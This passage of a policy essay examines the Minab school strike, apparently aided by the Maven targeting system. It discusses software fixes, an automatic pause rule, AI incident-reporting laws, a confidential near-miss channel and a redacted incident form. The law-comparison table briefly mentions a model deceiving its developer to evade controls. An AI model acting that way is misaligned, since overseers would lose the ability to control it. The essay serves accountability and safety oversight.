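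If the fault is in the model, investigators would search strike records by software version and replay the recommendations. They can do this only if the military kept a record for each target.

### Correcting the data and the software

The military has already changed Maven because of Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports dozens of changes by CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its checks on planned targets before a strike.

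Automatic flags could be a real improvement because they would check every target without relying on a tired reviewer to notice something first. Military experts told Semafor that reviewers would normally recheck a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and request a computer comparison of satellite images if they noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for the school.

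Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst resolves a flag only inside Maven, the wrong entry could still mislead people who use other software. The flag should therefore go to a named person at the agency that owns the entry, with a deadline, and stay on the record until that person has dealt with it.

The number of false alarms also matters. If the new check caught 90 percent of the 260 outdated records in the example but also flagged 10 percent of the 12,740 sound ones, reviewers would see 234 correct flags and 1,274 false ones. Fewer than one in six flags would be right, and reviewers might soon dismiss them all. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the real error rates. It could measure them by running the updated software on the saved inputs from Minab and on a few hundred ordinary targets.

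Better flags may not have been enough at Minab, where senior commanders reportedly bypassed the databases' existing warnings about old data. Two sources told Cohen that the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. If the sources are right, the military needs a rule about who may override such a warning, and anyone who does should have to record a reason.

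Staffing cuts were another cause that Pentagon investigators found, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The newsletter is hostile to the Trump administration and also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Software changes would not address the staffing cuts, and none of the reported changes would restore the lost staff.

### Whether to pause

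Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that Congress require the military to suspend an AI system automatically in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. That evidence would also trigger an independent review of the data and approvals, and the military would have to explain publicly what the system had contributed. Hudson notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

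He compares the rule to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions of a service that has failed too often. The service keeps running, though, so the comparison supports a weaker rule than his.

The Pentagon does not appear to have answered this proposal, but its officials' case for Maven suggests how they would respond. At the conference that Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, presented AI as a way to make better decisions faster. Maven supported almost all of the US strikes in Iran, Hudson writes, so suspending it would have slowed nearly the whole campaign, including attacks on launchers that threatened US troops. Staff would have had to go back to moving detections between systems by hand, which causes its own errors. An enemy might also fake civilian deaths to trigger a pause. If Crootof's Lawfare article is right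 that the fault lies in how the Pentagon chooses targets, suspending the software would not fix the main problem.

There is little evidence for the claim that the software protects civilians, since Shabibi found no sign that early Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The objection about the scope of a pause is much stronger, but a narrower rule would meet most of it by pausing only the use that went wrong. After Minab, the military could have paused strikes on fixed sites with old imagery until someone had checked new imagery, while continuing everything else.

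The pause could begin when the military itself finds that a US weapon probably killed ten or more civilians or hit a school or hospital. Such a finding would be harder for an enemy to fake than a news report. The early reviews of the Minab strike took about a week, so the pause could have begun around 7 March, with 30 days of the campaign left. A commander could make an exception to defend forces under attack, but would have to sign for it. Someone outside the command would lift the pause after seeing a test of the correction.

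Some legitimate targets would escape during the delay, and a missile battery left alone can kill people too. But a strike on a building that has been on file for years can usually wait another day. The pause has to be automatic because a command under pressure to keep up its pace is badly placed to judge whether to slow down.

### What AI incident laws require

Outside the military, governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions and deadlines in three of these laws.

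| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the largest "frontier" models | Large frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The national regulator where the incident happened |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days, cut to 10 after a death and to 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
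| Events that harmed nobody | Only some, such as a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | The same | No |
| Military use | Leaves harm from lawful federal activity out of "catastrophic risk", and gives way to conflicting federal contracts | Probably similar, since New York adopted California's definition of an incident | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

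None of them would have required a report on Minab. In California, the harm must come from a "catastrophic risk", a loss of control, or the theft or alteration of a model. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and the model must have done something specific, such as acting without meaningful human oversight. The school strike killed far more than 50 people, but people approved the targets. California also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The UN mission's finding would put that exclusion in dispute, but the strike would still not meet the other conditions.

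The European exclusion is broader because it covers the whole system. If a similar fault in a high-risk civilian system killed a hospital patient in Germany, the provider would have ten days to report it. California's law doesn't exempt a company just because it sells to the military, so a frontier developer that lost control of a model on a military network might still have to report any resulting death, unless its contract prevented that. Companies whose vision models fall below the law's size threshold have no such duty.

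### How a public database recorded Minab

Public databases record AI incidents without relying on company reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news coverage. The monitor has at least two entries on the school strike, both with AI-generated summaries.

OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* puts the death toll from the school strike at over 175 and says Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack". It classes the system's task as recognising objects. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* covers the first day of strikes, including the one on the school, but classes the task as making recommendations. A count of entries would therefore include the school strike twice, and a breakdown by task would put it in two categories.

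Neither entry gives the software version, the inputs, the disputed target record or any analysis of the cause. Both also state as fact something the public evidence doesn't establish, since nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Maven recommended the school. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views. The entries are useful for finding news articles, but an engineer could not use them to fix a fault.

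### A confidential channel for near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misread an approach chart. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and dangerous conditions. NASA's analysts may call a reporter for details, and then remove the identifying information. They send alerts to whoever can fix the hazard and publish lessons for everyone else. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within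 ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Logs alone would probably miss many targeting errors too.

A military version could work in much the same way:

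1. Anyone who works on targets, including contractors, could file a report from inside Maven. It might concern a wrong label that a reviewer caught, a strike that a crew called off, or a warning that everyone ignores.
2. The report would go to a small office outside the combatant commands and outside the office that buys Maven. Its staff would call the reporter, then remove the name and unit.
3. They would send the problem to the database owner or the software's developer with a deadline, and tell the reporter the result.
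4. Commanders could not punish an honest mistake that someone reported within ten days. Crimes, and strikes that had already harmed civilians, would go to investigators instead.

Under this system, the analyst's 2019 note about Minab would have become an open question with somebody responsible for answering it.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would once have been an obvious place for the office, but it has few staff left. Current and former officials said in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) that the wider programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year if the administration had not dismantled it. A government-funded research centre whose staff already work with secret data could instead do the job that NASA does for aviation.

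Confidentiality is harder to keep in a targeting cell of 20 people than among all US airline pilots, because colleagues may guess who filed a report. Staff may also distrust any promise of protection. Cohen recounts that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after an assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president. Voluntary reports can't measure how common a fault is, since a command that files none may have few errors or staff who are afraid to report them. Investigators can use the reports to decide where to take a random sample.

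### A report that leaves out the secrets

After a strike, other users and the developer need a short account of the fault, one they can read without access to the whole file. The form below draws on the frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues compare and uses the invented warehouse case as an example.

| Field | Example entry | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Harm to civilians (other choices: near miss, or fault found in testing) | The operation's name |
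| Dates | Month of the strike, and the date when someone found the fault, each marked known or estimated | The exact time and place |
| System | Supplier, product and version of every component involved | The network and its users |
| Use | Proposed fixed sites from database entries and intelligence reports | The sources of the reports |
| Fault | Treated a seven-year-old entry as current | The site and the confidence cut-off |
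| AI's role | Contributing factor, probable | Individual testimony |
| Evidence | Recommended the site in 184 of 200 replays with the old entry, and in 6 of 200 with a corrected one | The original inputs |
| Human and organisational causes | Reviewers had little time and did not see the imagery's date | Names, staff numbers and shift patterns |
| Harm | Civilians killed and injured, as a range if uncertain | Victims' names, unless their families agree |
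| Who else is at risk | Users of the same version or of entries with imagery more than five years old | The list of those entries |
| Correction | What changed, who tested it, and the result | Details that would help an attacker |

The field for human causes could follow an aviation industry scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe. It sorts causes into organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions in which people worked, and the unsafe acts themselves. An officer who had to consider all four would find it harder to stop at the reviewer's mistake.

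Besides a description of the fault, the developer needs to know what input the model received, because the surrounding software may have removed the imagery's date before the model read the entry. In that case, retraining the model would not fix the fault, and the company that built the surrounding software would have to act. The developer also needs a way to reproduce the fault. Investigators could write a record for an invented site, with the same mix of old imagery and recent review date, and run it through the model 200 times. If the model recommended the invented site about as often as it had recommended the warehouse, the developer could use that record on its own computers without seeing anything secret. Images are harder to imitate, so a vision model's engineers might have to examine the real frame on a military network.

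In return, the developer should say which other versions and customers have the same fault and when a fix will be ready. A general-purpose language model that relies on an old record because its review date is recent could make the same error with a patient's file. The full form should stay on classified networks, and the military can publish a shorter version once it has fixed the fault.

### What Congress has proposed

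The closest American proposal is Section 1501 of the *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. It would create a Department of Defense programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the programme groundbreaking in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. Hudson points out that the House bill's wider rules on targeting software would not pause a system after a disaster or guarantee the public an answer.

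The programme is still a proposal. A newer text of the whole bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, and Congress had not yet enacted it. Senator Gillibrand's separate bill on secure and accountable military use of AI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), went to the Armed Services Committee in June.

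Section 1504 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, sets up a working group to help the department's data systems share information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. That could eventually help a note like the analyst's reach the target database, but creating the group does not give anyone a duty to warn.

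If the incident programme becomes law, its value will depend largely on which incidents it covers. The software at Minab may have worked as designed while displaying a wrong entry, and a definition limited to malfunctions would exclude such a case.
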